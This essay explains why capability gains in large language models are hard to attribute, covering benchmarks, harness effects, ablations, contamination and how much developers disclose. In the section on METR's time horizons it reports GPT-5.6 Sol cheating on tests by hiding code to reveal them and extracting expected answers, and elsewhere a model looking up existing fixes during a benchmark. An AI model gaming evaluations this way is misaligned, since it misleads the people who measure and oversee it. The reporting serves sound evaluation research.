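# Why the reasons for capability jumps in large language models often stay unexplained, and how developers report them

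## What would it mean to explain why a newer model is better?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous amount of text and then produces text itself, from short answers to working software. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic release new models every few months and compare each one with its predecessor on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Sometimes a new model scores far above the old one, and the public learns little about why. Companies keep some of the reasons to themselves, and nobody knows the rest. People easily confuse the two cases, partly because "why is it better?" can mean several things.

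### How developers build and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. A number called a weight, or parameter, sets the strength of each connection, and a model's parameter count is the number of these weights. (In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of them are active for each token, which is a word or part of a word.) Programmers don't choose the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how a training algorithm adjusts them when the model makes mistakes, so that useful patterns form in the network without anyone having coded them. A developer can therefore list every weight in a model and still be unable to say how the model adds two numbers.

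Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and it learns to predict the next token of each text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in pre-training and the later training stages, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pre-training produces a base model, which is not yet much use as an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. Given "Fix the bug in this file", it may add another request in the same style.

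Post-training changes how the model responds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training adjusts the language model's weights to make highly rated answers more probable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to judge the answers. For example, the model writes code, the program tests it, and the reward depends on the result. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) sums up the three methods as teaching form, taste and judgement. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation.

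Inference is the use of the trained model. With the same weights, a model often does better at mathematics and coding when it uses more compute at inference, either by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering or by making several attempts at a problem. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, supplies the prompt, connects the model to tools such as a file editor, stores notes and triggers retries.

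A new release usually changes several of these things at once. Within the same few months, the developer may have filtered the data differently, enlarged the model, written new reinforcement-learning tasks and allowed longer reasoning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so outsiders can't assume that the newer model is simply bigger.

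### How a benchmark produces a score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as one problem with a criterion for success, a trial as one attempt at it, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, each task is a reported bug in a real software project. The model edits the code, the grader runs the project's tests, and the attempt passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others. The benchmark score is the share of tasks that pass. Because the model reads and edits files through software called a harness, the score measures the model and the harness together. Anthropic adds in another engineering post that every other part of the set-up, including the hardware, can also affect the result.

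The number of attempts also matters, since a model's output varies from run to run. Evaluators write pass@1 for success on the first try and pass@k for at least one success in k tries. A model with a 40% chance on every task would reach about 78% with three tries, because it would fail all three only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of the time. If a model always solved the same 40% of tasks and never the rest, more tries would not raise its score. In either case, an old model's pass@1 score should not be compared with a new model's pass@3 score.

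### When a gain counts as a jump

In an invented example, Model A solves 200 of the 500 tasks on a coding benchmark, or 40%. Six months later the same developer releases Model B, which solves 350, or 70%. In between, the developer did a larger pre-training run, added new reinforcement-learning tasks and built a new harness.

A capability jump is a rise in measured performance from one model to the next that is larger than expected from the earlier trend, so identifying one requires establishing what that trend was. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a study of sudden advances in technology generally, measures a jump as the number of years the gain would have taken at the previous rate, minus the number it actually took. For example, if a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by two units a year, and now stands at 800, it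 has made 100 years' progress in five and is 95 years ahead of its trend.

Suppose the developer's last three models, released six months apart, scored 30%, 35% and 40%, a gain of ten points a year. At that rate, Model B's thirty-point gain would have taken three years. It took half a year, so Model B is two and a half years ahead of the trend.

The figure is only as reliable as the trend behind it. Three models give weak evidence of a trend, and AI Impacts reserved the word "robust" for clear departures from an established trend, not points that miss a line drawn through sparse or noisy data. After two leaps in a row, its researchers would generally start a new, steeper trend, against which a third leap of the same size might not stand out. The choice of benchmark also matters, because anyone who searches fifty benchmarks for the steepest gain will probably find something that resembles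 a jump. Percentage scores stop at 100, so the successor to a model that scores 80% cannot gain thirty points, however much better it is.

### Four questions inside one "why"

Someone who asks why Model B is better may want to know any of the following:

- Is the gain real, or did the conditions of measurement change?
- Which changes in compute, data or method produced it, and how much did each contribute? An answer to this is a training explanation.
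- What changed in the model's internal computation, so that it now solves tasks it used to fail? An answer to this is a mechanistic explanation.
- Who or what produced the advance: human researchers, AI systems that assisted them, or more hardware?

The ethologist Niko Tinbergen separated four questions about why an animal behaves as it does, including what mechanism produces the behaviour and how the behaviour develops over the animal's life. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1*, a page on the study of machine behaviour, uses his scheme to sort questions about machines. The distinction between mechanism and development applies well to language models. A complete record of a training run does not show what the finished network computes, just as a complete record of how a bird learned its song would not show how its nerves and muscles produce the notes.

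### Is the thirty-point gain real?

Luck is easy to rule out in the invented case. If the 500 tasks are a fair sample of coding problems, the statistical uncertainty (one standard error) in the difference between the two scores is about three percentage points, and the gain is ten times that.

The harness is another matter. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter post from a research organisation that runs its own tests, names the scaffold as the largest single influence on scores in coding tests of this kind. The remedy is to run both models with both harnesses, keeping the number of attempts and the allowance for reasoning the same. Imagine these results:

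| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 52% |
| Model B | 61% | 70% |

The new harness adds 12 points to Model A's score and 9 to Model B's. Model B leads by 21 points with the old harness and by 18 with the new one. So roughly two thirds of the published gain comes from the model, and the exact share depends on which harness is held fixed.

Anyone who can pay for the runs can fill in such a table, as long as both models are still available and the developer publishes the harness. If the developer keeps the harness private, outsiders can still compare the models on a harness of their own, but they cannot tell how much of the advertised thirty points came from the developer's harness.

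Checking for contamination (test problems or their solutions in the training data) requires other evidence. Outsiders can write new tasks and see whether Model B keeps its lead on them. Only someone with access to the training data can search it for the original tasks.

### Which training changes produced it?

That leaves 18 points to explain when both models use the new harness. The developer made two changes to training, and the direct way to separate their effects is an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one ingredient of training and holds the rest fixed. Here the developer would train two more models, the larger base model on the old reinforcement-learning tasks and the smaller base model on the new ones. Both base models already exist, so this requires two rounds of post-training but no new pre-training.

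Suppose the larger base model trained on the old tasks scores 57%, and the smaller base model trained on the new tasks scores 62%. Model A scores 52%, so the larger pre-training run adds five points by itself and the new tasks add ten. Model B is eighteen points ahead of Model A, so the remaining three points come from combining the two changes, perhaps because the larger base model learns more from the same tasks. This is a full training explanation. If the developer says only that it "scaled up pre-training and improved reinforcement learning", it names the same causes without the amounts, and readers can't tell whether the new tasks mattered twice as much as the larger run or hardly at all.

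Developers can also test checkpoints, the copies of a model they save during training, which takes less compute than running an ablation. If the score climbs steeply while the model trains on the new tasks, the gain appeared at that stage. This is weaker evidence than an ablation that the new tasks caused the gain, since training the larger base model on the old tasks might have raised the score just as much.

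The developer holds all of this evidence. Customers who use Model B through a paid interface have neither the base models nor the tasks. Publishing the weights of the two finished models would not let outsiders run the ablation, which also requires the base models, both sets of tasks and the settings for training on them. Even the developer may not have the result, if nobody there thought the two extra models were worth the computing power.

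### What changed inside the model?

Even if the developer has the full ablation and knows that the new tasks added ten points, it still does not know how training on those tasks changed the network. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr to set out what a fuller account would contain, and illustrates them with a cash register. The first level is what the machine computes, which is sums. The second is the procedure it follows, which is to add decimal digits, starting with the least significant, and carry to the next column when a total reaches ten. The third is the gears or circuits that carry out the procedure.

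An account of the first sort might be that Model B fixes bugs whose cause is in a different file from the error message, while Model A edits the file where the message appears. Anyone who can read the records of both models' attempts can establish this. An account of the procedure might be that Model B internally represents which functions call which and traces an error backwards along those calls. An account of the machinery would locate the groups of units that carry this representation. If researchers switched off those units and Model B then failed at exactly the tasks Model A had failed, they would have good reason to call the mechanism a cause of the improvement.

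The later steps require the weights and the ability to intervene on the model while it runs. For a closed model, only the developer and people it gives access to can do this work, while anyone with enough hardware can try it on a model with published weights. Having the weights does not guarantee success, though. He and colleagues cite the worm *C. elegans*. Neuroscientists mapped all its neurons and connections, but the map alone did not show how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour.

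### Who or what produced the advance?

A training explanation attributes ten points to the new tasks, but it doesn't cover where the tasks came from. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and that an earlier AI model drafted 8,000, while engineers checked those drafts and wrote the other 2,000. Similarly, the larger pre-training run became possible when the company doubled its stock of chips.

The company's internal records would settle most of the factual questions, such as who proposed the idea, which code came from an AI system, how many hours the engineers spent, and how many chips ran and for how long. They would not settle how much credit the AI system deserves, because that depends on what would have happened without it. If the engineers could have written the same 8,000 tasks by hand in six more months, the AI system saved six months. If they would never have attempted the job, it may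 account for most of the ten points. Even the developer has to estimate what would have happened, though with better information than an outsider has.

### The unknown and the undisclosed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists two separate obstacles to managing the risks of AI: the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Both leave the public without an explanation of why a newer model is better, and outsiders cannot always tell which one is responsible.

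In the invented case, the answers may be missing for three reasons. The developer may have run the ablation but not published the result, in which case a disclosure rule or an outside inspector could help. Or the developer may never have run it, in which case nobody knows the training explanation, although two rounds of post-training would settle the matter. An inspector could usefully report that the ablation was never run, but would have to ask for the experiment to get the answer. Finally, the mechanism inside Model B may be beyond any existing method, in which case only further research can help, and neither money nor openness would produce an explanation soon.

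According to the report, limits on disclosure are sometimes necessary to protect trade secrets. For example, a rival that learned which tasks gave Model B its ten points could write similar ones. The report also notes that low transparency makes it harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study the systems.

A developer's admission of ignorance needs to be interpreted as carefully as its silence. Suppose the developer of Model B says it does not fully understand why the model improved so much. That would be true if the developer had never measured the effects of the larger pre-training run and the new tasks separately, or if it had measured each effect to the nearest point but could not say what had changed inside the network.

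## How much of a reported jump is real?

In the invented case, roughly a third of Model B's thirty-point gain came from its new harness. Comparisons between real models have the same problem and several others. A strict scoring rule or leaked answers can make a modest improvement look large, and a benchmark with many faulty questions can hide a large improvement.

### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

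Researchers first debated whether these jumps were real by comparing models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, which means nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sudden rise often came from the choice of metric. Many of the tests gave credit only for a perfect answer, so a sum with one wrong digit scored zero, just as a nonsense answer would. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how far each was from the correct one, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

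The effect can be very strong. Suppose a task has 30 steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake spoils the result. The model then completes the task with probability p³⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Steps right, on average | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.0 | 4% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 21% |
| 98% | 29.4 | 55% |
| 99% | 29.7 | 74% |

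The model in the bottom row is less than three steps better than the one in the top row with partial credit, but seventy percentage points better with all-or-nothing scoring. Both figures are correct. The tenfold fall in the error rate is a substantial improvement, and someone who needs the whole task done goes from one success in about 24 attempts to three in four. But it would be a mistake to infer from the seventy points that a new ability appeared between the two models. The calculation assumes that the model never corrects its own errors, so a model that learns to check its work can do better than the table suggests.

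The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps, but lists others that remain. One appears when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points. The results fall into two clusters, runs that acquired the ability and runs that did not. The average across many runs can rise gradually with model size as more of them succeed, which hides the fact that each run either has the ability or lacks it.

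### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules and goals the model has to discover by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number human testers took. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize published two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one it calls the Provider Adapter.

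The standard harness is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had worked out why this matters about five weeks earlier, in July 2026. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness discarded the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the earliest moves as well. Enabling both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens it produced to a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its finding.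 In the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none, far above its score at maximum effort in the standard harness.

Press coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92 points. TNW, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness and admitted that its own launch coverage had omitted this. On the standard harness, the gain is 55 points. With reasoning retained for both models, it is about 62, but this compares Sol's score on the public games in OpenAI's harness with Astra's score on a separate set in ARC Prize's harness. The change of harness therefore accounts for between a third and two fifths of the 92 points, and the remaining gain is still very large.

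ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair comparison between developers, while OpenAI recommends the settings its customers get. Either setup can measure a jump if the older and newer models both run on it. But Astra scores at least 96.7% with the adapter at every level of reasoning effort, which leaves a successor almost no room to show improvement. In the standard harness, its scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% across the same levels.

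Safety filters cause a similar ambiguity. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks and found that filters against dangerous requests lowered the scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. They made a second leaderboard that excludes cybersecurity, biology and alignment and gives partial credit in law and finance. They consider both leaderboards defensible. A new model with a stricter filter could score below its predecessor on work it is able to do.

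### Faulty tests and leaked answers

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks based on real software bugs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Most often, the tests required a detail of the solution, such as a particular function name, that the task description never mentions. Other tests checked for features missing from the description.

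That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no information beyond the task descriptions would be unlikely to score above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. A much better model might therefore have gained only three or four points, which readers would have mistaken for a slowdown.

Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned when the software had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description left out. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. They do not explain that rise by themselves, since earlier models may have solved some of them in the same way. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI,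 Anthropic and Google, about every task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. This is good evidence that they had seen the material in training, but it does not show how many points each gained from it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and later audited that too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws its recommendation. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers counted 249.

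These counts limit how much of the rise can be due to broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means 587 tasks passed. If the engineers are right that only 482 tasks are sound, at least 105 of the passes were on broken ones, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or earlier exposure to the answer. Broken tasks make up 34% of the benchmark, so they can account for at most 34 points of the 57-point rise, and only if models went from passing none of them to passing all of them. The other 23 points or more came from sound tasks, though some of that gain could still be contamination, which the count of broken tasks does not measure.

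Models can also look up answers during the test. The blog Hyrax (2026) describes an experiment by Cursor, which makes coding software. Cursor found that in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix from the project's version history or the web. After Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If this second-hand account is accurate, the model could solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix, since they made up about 55 points of the original score and it lost only 14. Counting lookups in the test records therefore exaggerates their effect on the score. Measuring that effect requires running the test again with lookups blocked.

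### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes evaluators cannot agree on a score even after reading the records. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June 2026, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had run on the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests, and in another it extracted source code that stated the expected answer.

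| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 12 hours. Sol's estimate is either level with that or more than twenty times as long, depending on how one counts the cheating.

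None of the three methods is satisfactory. Counting every cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which the Cursor experiment suggests is often wrong. Counting it as a success gives credit for finding holes in the test. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, which are needed to determine how far the horizon extends. The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Even without the cheating, the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

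METR does not consider any of its three figures for Sol to be robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its best competitors, based on the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Choosing what to compare

In April 2025 Meta announced a very high rank for its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned the rank, and Meta released a different version. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. Picking the best of many variants raises the score even when nothing has improved. If 27 variants are equally good, the top score will average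 about two standard errors above their true level.

Comparisons between models have not become much cleaner since. In November 2026, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. IBTimes UK, in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. Those nine tasks are 7% of the test, enough to shift a 5.5-point lead if they were unusually easy or hard. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings, but Fable's was higher, so this difference probably didn't favour Astra.

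Two developers may report the same benchmark but use different versions, tools or subsets of tasks. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found this sort of mismatch throughout the 22 model and system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, that they collected for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. Even when two developers both publish long tables of results, there can be very few pairs of scores that a reader can safely subtract.

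### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

One way around the weaknesses of any single benchmark is to combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. (Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI.) Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

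expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The same gain in capability can raise a benchmark score a lot or hardly at all, depending on where the model starts. One way to model this is with an S-shaped curve that has two parameters. The first is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability at which the expected score is 50%, and the second is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The older ARC-AGI benchmark has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 145 should score 48% and a model at 150 should score 72%. Going from 160 to 165 would raise the score only from about 96% to 98%.

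On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. The second increase is more than seven times the first in percentage points, but the two are almost equal on the logistic curve, where each raises α(C − D) by about three. This calculation is rough, because a score of 0.4% is too close to zero to be precise and the formula may fit a measure of efficiency poorly. Still, it suggests that Sol's improvement over GPT-5.5 was about as large as Astra's over Sol, but at scores so low that few people would notice it.

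Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from published scores, which is possible because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind paid for the work. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

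The best models all score near 100% on old benchmarks and near zero on the hardest new ones, so estimates of their capability depend on a handful of tests in between. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues add that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which hardly any model has done well. When a model does well on one of them, its score changes the estimates of both the benchmark's difficulty and the model's capability.

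The resulting uncertainty is large compared with the gap between one release and the next. In Epoch AI's table, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1, and all three intervals overlap. Sol's place there is consistent with METR's judgement. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an error of three points either way equals about eleven weeks of progress. A model two months ahead of the trend would be hard to tell from one on it. The index is more useful for detecting large discrepancies. The released Llama 4 Maverick scores 133.0, more than eleven points below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out a week earlier.

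Detecting a change in the trend is harder still. Ho and colleagues simulated data in which the rate of progress doubled, and with realistic noise their method detected the change within two or three months. When they simulated data with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average. In the real data, it found a break in April 2024, after which capability grew 1.95 times as fast, just under their threshold of two. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate.

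### Checking whether a gain is real

The first thing to check is the test set-up. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) began its own tests on SWE-bench Pro by reproducing the figures that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. If an outside tester cannot reproduce the old model's score, a higher score for the new one means little. Both models should then run under the same conditions, as Models A and B did in the invented case. If the benchmark is all-or-nothing, scoring the results again with partial credit shows how much of the gain comes from the scoring rule.

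New tasks help against contamination. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on software vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026 because it was concerned that the model's exposure to older ones had affected the results. Private tests also help. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes an index of model performance, gave private tests more weight in the index in September and dropped a science benchmark that the best models had saturated. Such revisions keep an index useful, but scores from different editions should not be compared.

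A real gain should also appear on tests that have little in common with the first. By this standard, the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is real but uneven. Astra scored six points higher than Sol on the same edition of Artificial Analysis's index. Scores rose from 40% to 59% on Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks on a computer's command line, but fell from 72% to 68% on DeepSWE, another coding test. Astra also did worse than Sol on a set of tasks from 44 occupations, where it took about half as many turns per task. A reader who had seen only the 55-point gain on the puzzle games would not have expected either decline.

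The last comparison is with ordinary work, for which outsiders depend on data that companies release. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay of November 2026, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models complete far shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. It also argues that at OpenAI the length of those tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The essay uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released any of similar detail. Benchmark tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to mark, while much real work is neither, so a model can improve much more on benchmarks than at real work.

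## What do developers say about why a new model is better, and what do they withhold?

Developers of closed models rarely publish a full training explanation like Model B's, which lists how many points each change contributed. They report test results at length and describe training briefly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June 2026, runs to 319 pages, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In the card, Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material.

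### The GPT-4 report

Developers used to disclose more. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the parameter count (175 billion), the number of tokens from each source of training data, and the training compute. It also trained eight models of different sizes on the same amount of text, so readers could see how much size contributed to performance.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. But the GPT-4 technical report gave no details of the model's architecture or size, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset or the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but did not explain which reason applied to which item. Details of the training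 method might help a rival, but it is hard to see how disclosing the number of chips would create a safety risk.

OpenAI did publish some evidence about GPT-4's gain. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model averaged 73.7% and the model after reinforcement learning from human feedback averaged 74.0%. So almost all of GPT-4's ability on these exams came from pre-training, though readers could not tell whether the improvement came from a larger model, better data or a better method. OpenAI had also predicted some of GPT-4's coding results from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, so a gain that looked like a jump to the public may have been close to what the company expected.

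OpenAI acknowledged that openness has scientific value, and planned to share further details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh that value against concerns about competition and safety.

By May 2025 the practice had spread, according to the commentary *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*. Researchers had proposed such cards as a kind of nutrition label covering architecture, training data and known limitations. The leading developers now filled them mainly with safety tests, while open-source developers still published their architectures. The commentary blames competition, which was one of OpenAI's two stated reasons, but the change in the cards doesn't show how much the other reason mattered.

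### Four ways of reporting a gain

The least informative claims report a result without giving a cause. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Readers can partly account for the lower cost, because OpenAI also cut its token prices by 20%, discounted repeated input more heavily and reported that the new model writes fewer tokens, but none of this explains the higher score. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 introduces the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 with gains in coding, computer use and long projects.

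A general phrase is slightly better than no explanation. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI credited "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Those areas cover nearly every stage of building a language model, so the phrase rules out very little. One test of such a sentence is whether it would be just as true of the previous model, and OpenAI could probably have written this one about GPT-5.6 Sol.

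Sometimes a developer describes what went into training but gives no amounts. OpenAI says that Astra received targeted training for professional environments, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that experienced professionals helped create data representing real office work. On AutomationBench, one of the professional tests in the launch tables, Astra scored 41.4%, compared with Sol's 18.1%, but it gained only 2.6 points on OpenAI's internal design tasks. The targeted training may explain the AutomationBench gain, but OpenAI doesn't report how much of the office-work data it used or what Astra would have scored without it.

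OpenAI says that Astra and an updated version of its Codex harness together complete web tasks 1.9 times as fast as Sol did, but again it doesn't say how much of the speedup came from each. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to run Sol in the new harness, as in the comparison of Models A and B.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, went much further in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024). It trained the model partly with multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict both the next token and the one after it. To measure the effect, DeepSeek trained two 229-billion-parameter models on the same 540 billion tokens, one with this method and one without. The method raised the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 44.5% to 53.7%, but raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems only from 72.3%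 to 74.0%. DeepSeek discarded the extra prediction module before testing, so both models used the same amount of compute to answer.

This is the kind of ablation that would explain Model B's gain. But it doesn't measure how many points multi-token prediction added to the finished DeepSeek-V3, which was about three times as large as the test model and trained on 27 times as much text. Even a detailed recipe is usually based on smaller experiments, and readers have to assume that the results hold for the full model.

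### What the 2026 documents disclose

OpenAI published information about GPT-6 Astra in several places. The data and training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has three short paragraphs. It mentions diverse datasets, filtering to reduce personal information, and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers. The third paragraph is about the scores of older models. The section gives no parameter count, compute figure or number of tokens.

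The training summary OpenAI published for the European Union is more specific. OpenAI states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. If so, Astra's lead over Sol did not come from giving Sol more post-training. OpenAI generated some of the training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and used specialised models for areas where data is scarce. It also trained Astra on ChatGPT and Codex conversations where users' settings allowed it. OpenAI crawled the web from about March 2013 to May 2026 and was still collecting other data in August, a few weeks before the launch.

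The quantities in the summary are far less useful. OpenAI had to choose one of three ranges for text and ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens". The range below runs from one billion to 10 trillion, a factor of 10,000. DeepSeek-V3, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024, would fall in the same range as Astra. Readers cannot tell from the form whether OpenAI used more data for Astra than for its predecessor, Sol, unless Sol was in a lower range. OpenAI also says that the answers apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. If those include GPT-6.2 Astra, readers will get no new figures to explain the later gain.

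OpenAI released the best-known figure about Astra's training through the press. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, in its largest training run, and that other models played a significant role in supervising the training for the first time. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had his own reasons to advertise the size of the run, posted a similar number on X, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

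The number of chips isn't enough to calculate training compute, which also depends on how long the chips run and how much of that time they spend waiting for data. The chip count also doesn't show how OpenAI divided the work between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Readers can infer from "largest training run" that compute went up, which makes it a candidate cause of the gain, but not how large the increase was.

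Anthropic discloses even less about the size of its models and the hardware it uses. *Behold Mythos!*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. Anthropic describes the data as including public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, and it used almost the same sentence for Opus 4.7, an earlier and weaker model. When Mythos 5.2 came out in November 2026, Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between its training section and previous ones (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

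The repetition matters more than the brevity, because even an accurate description cannot explain the difference between the old model and the new one if it fits both. Anthropic could leave out almost everything else and still help readers by saying what had changed since the previous card, such as whether it had enlarged the base model or kept the same one.

Anthropic also fills in the European form. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 answers "not applicable" to the question about dependence on other models. That suggests Opus 5 is not a further-trained version of Opus 4.8, a possibility that the word "upgrade" in the system card leaves open.

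The table below compares these two closed models with two older open releases. DeepSeek has since released V4, and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, dates from November 2025.

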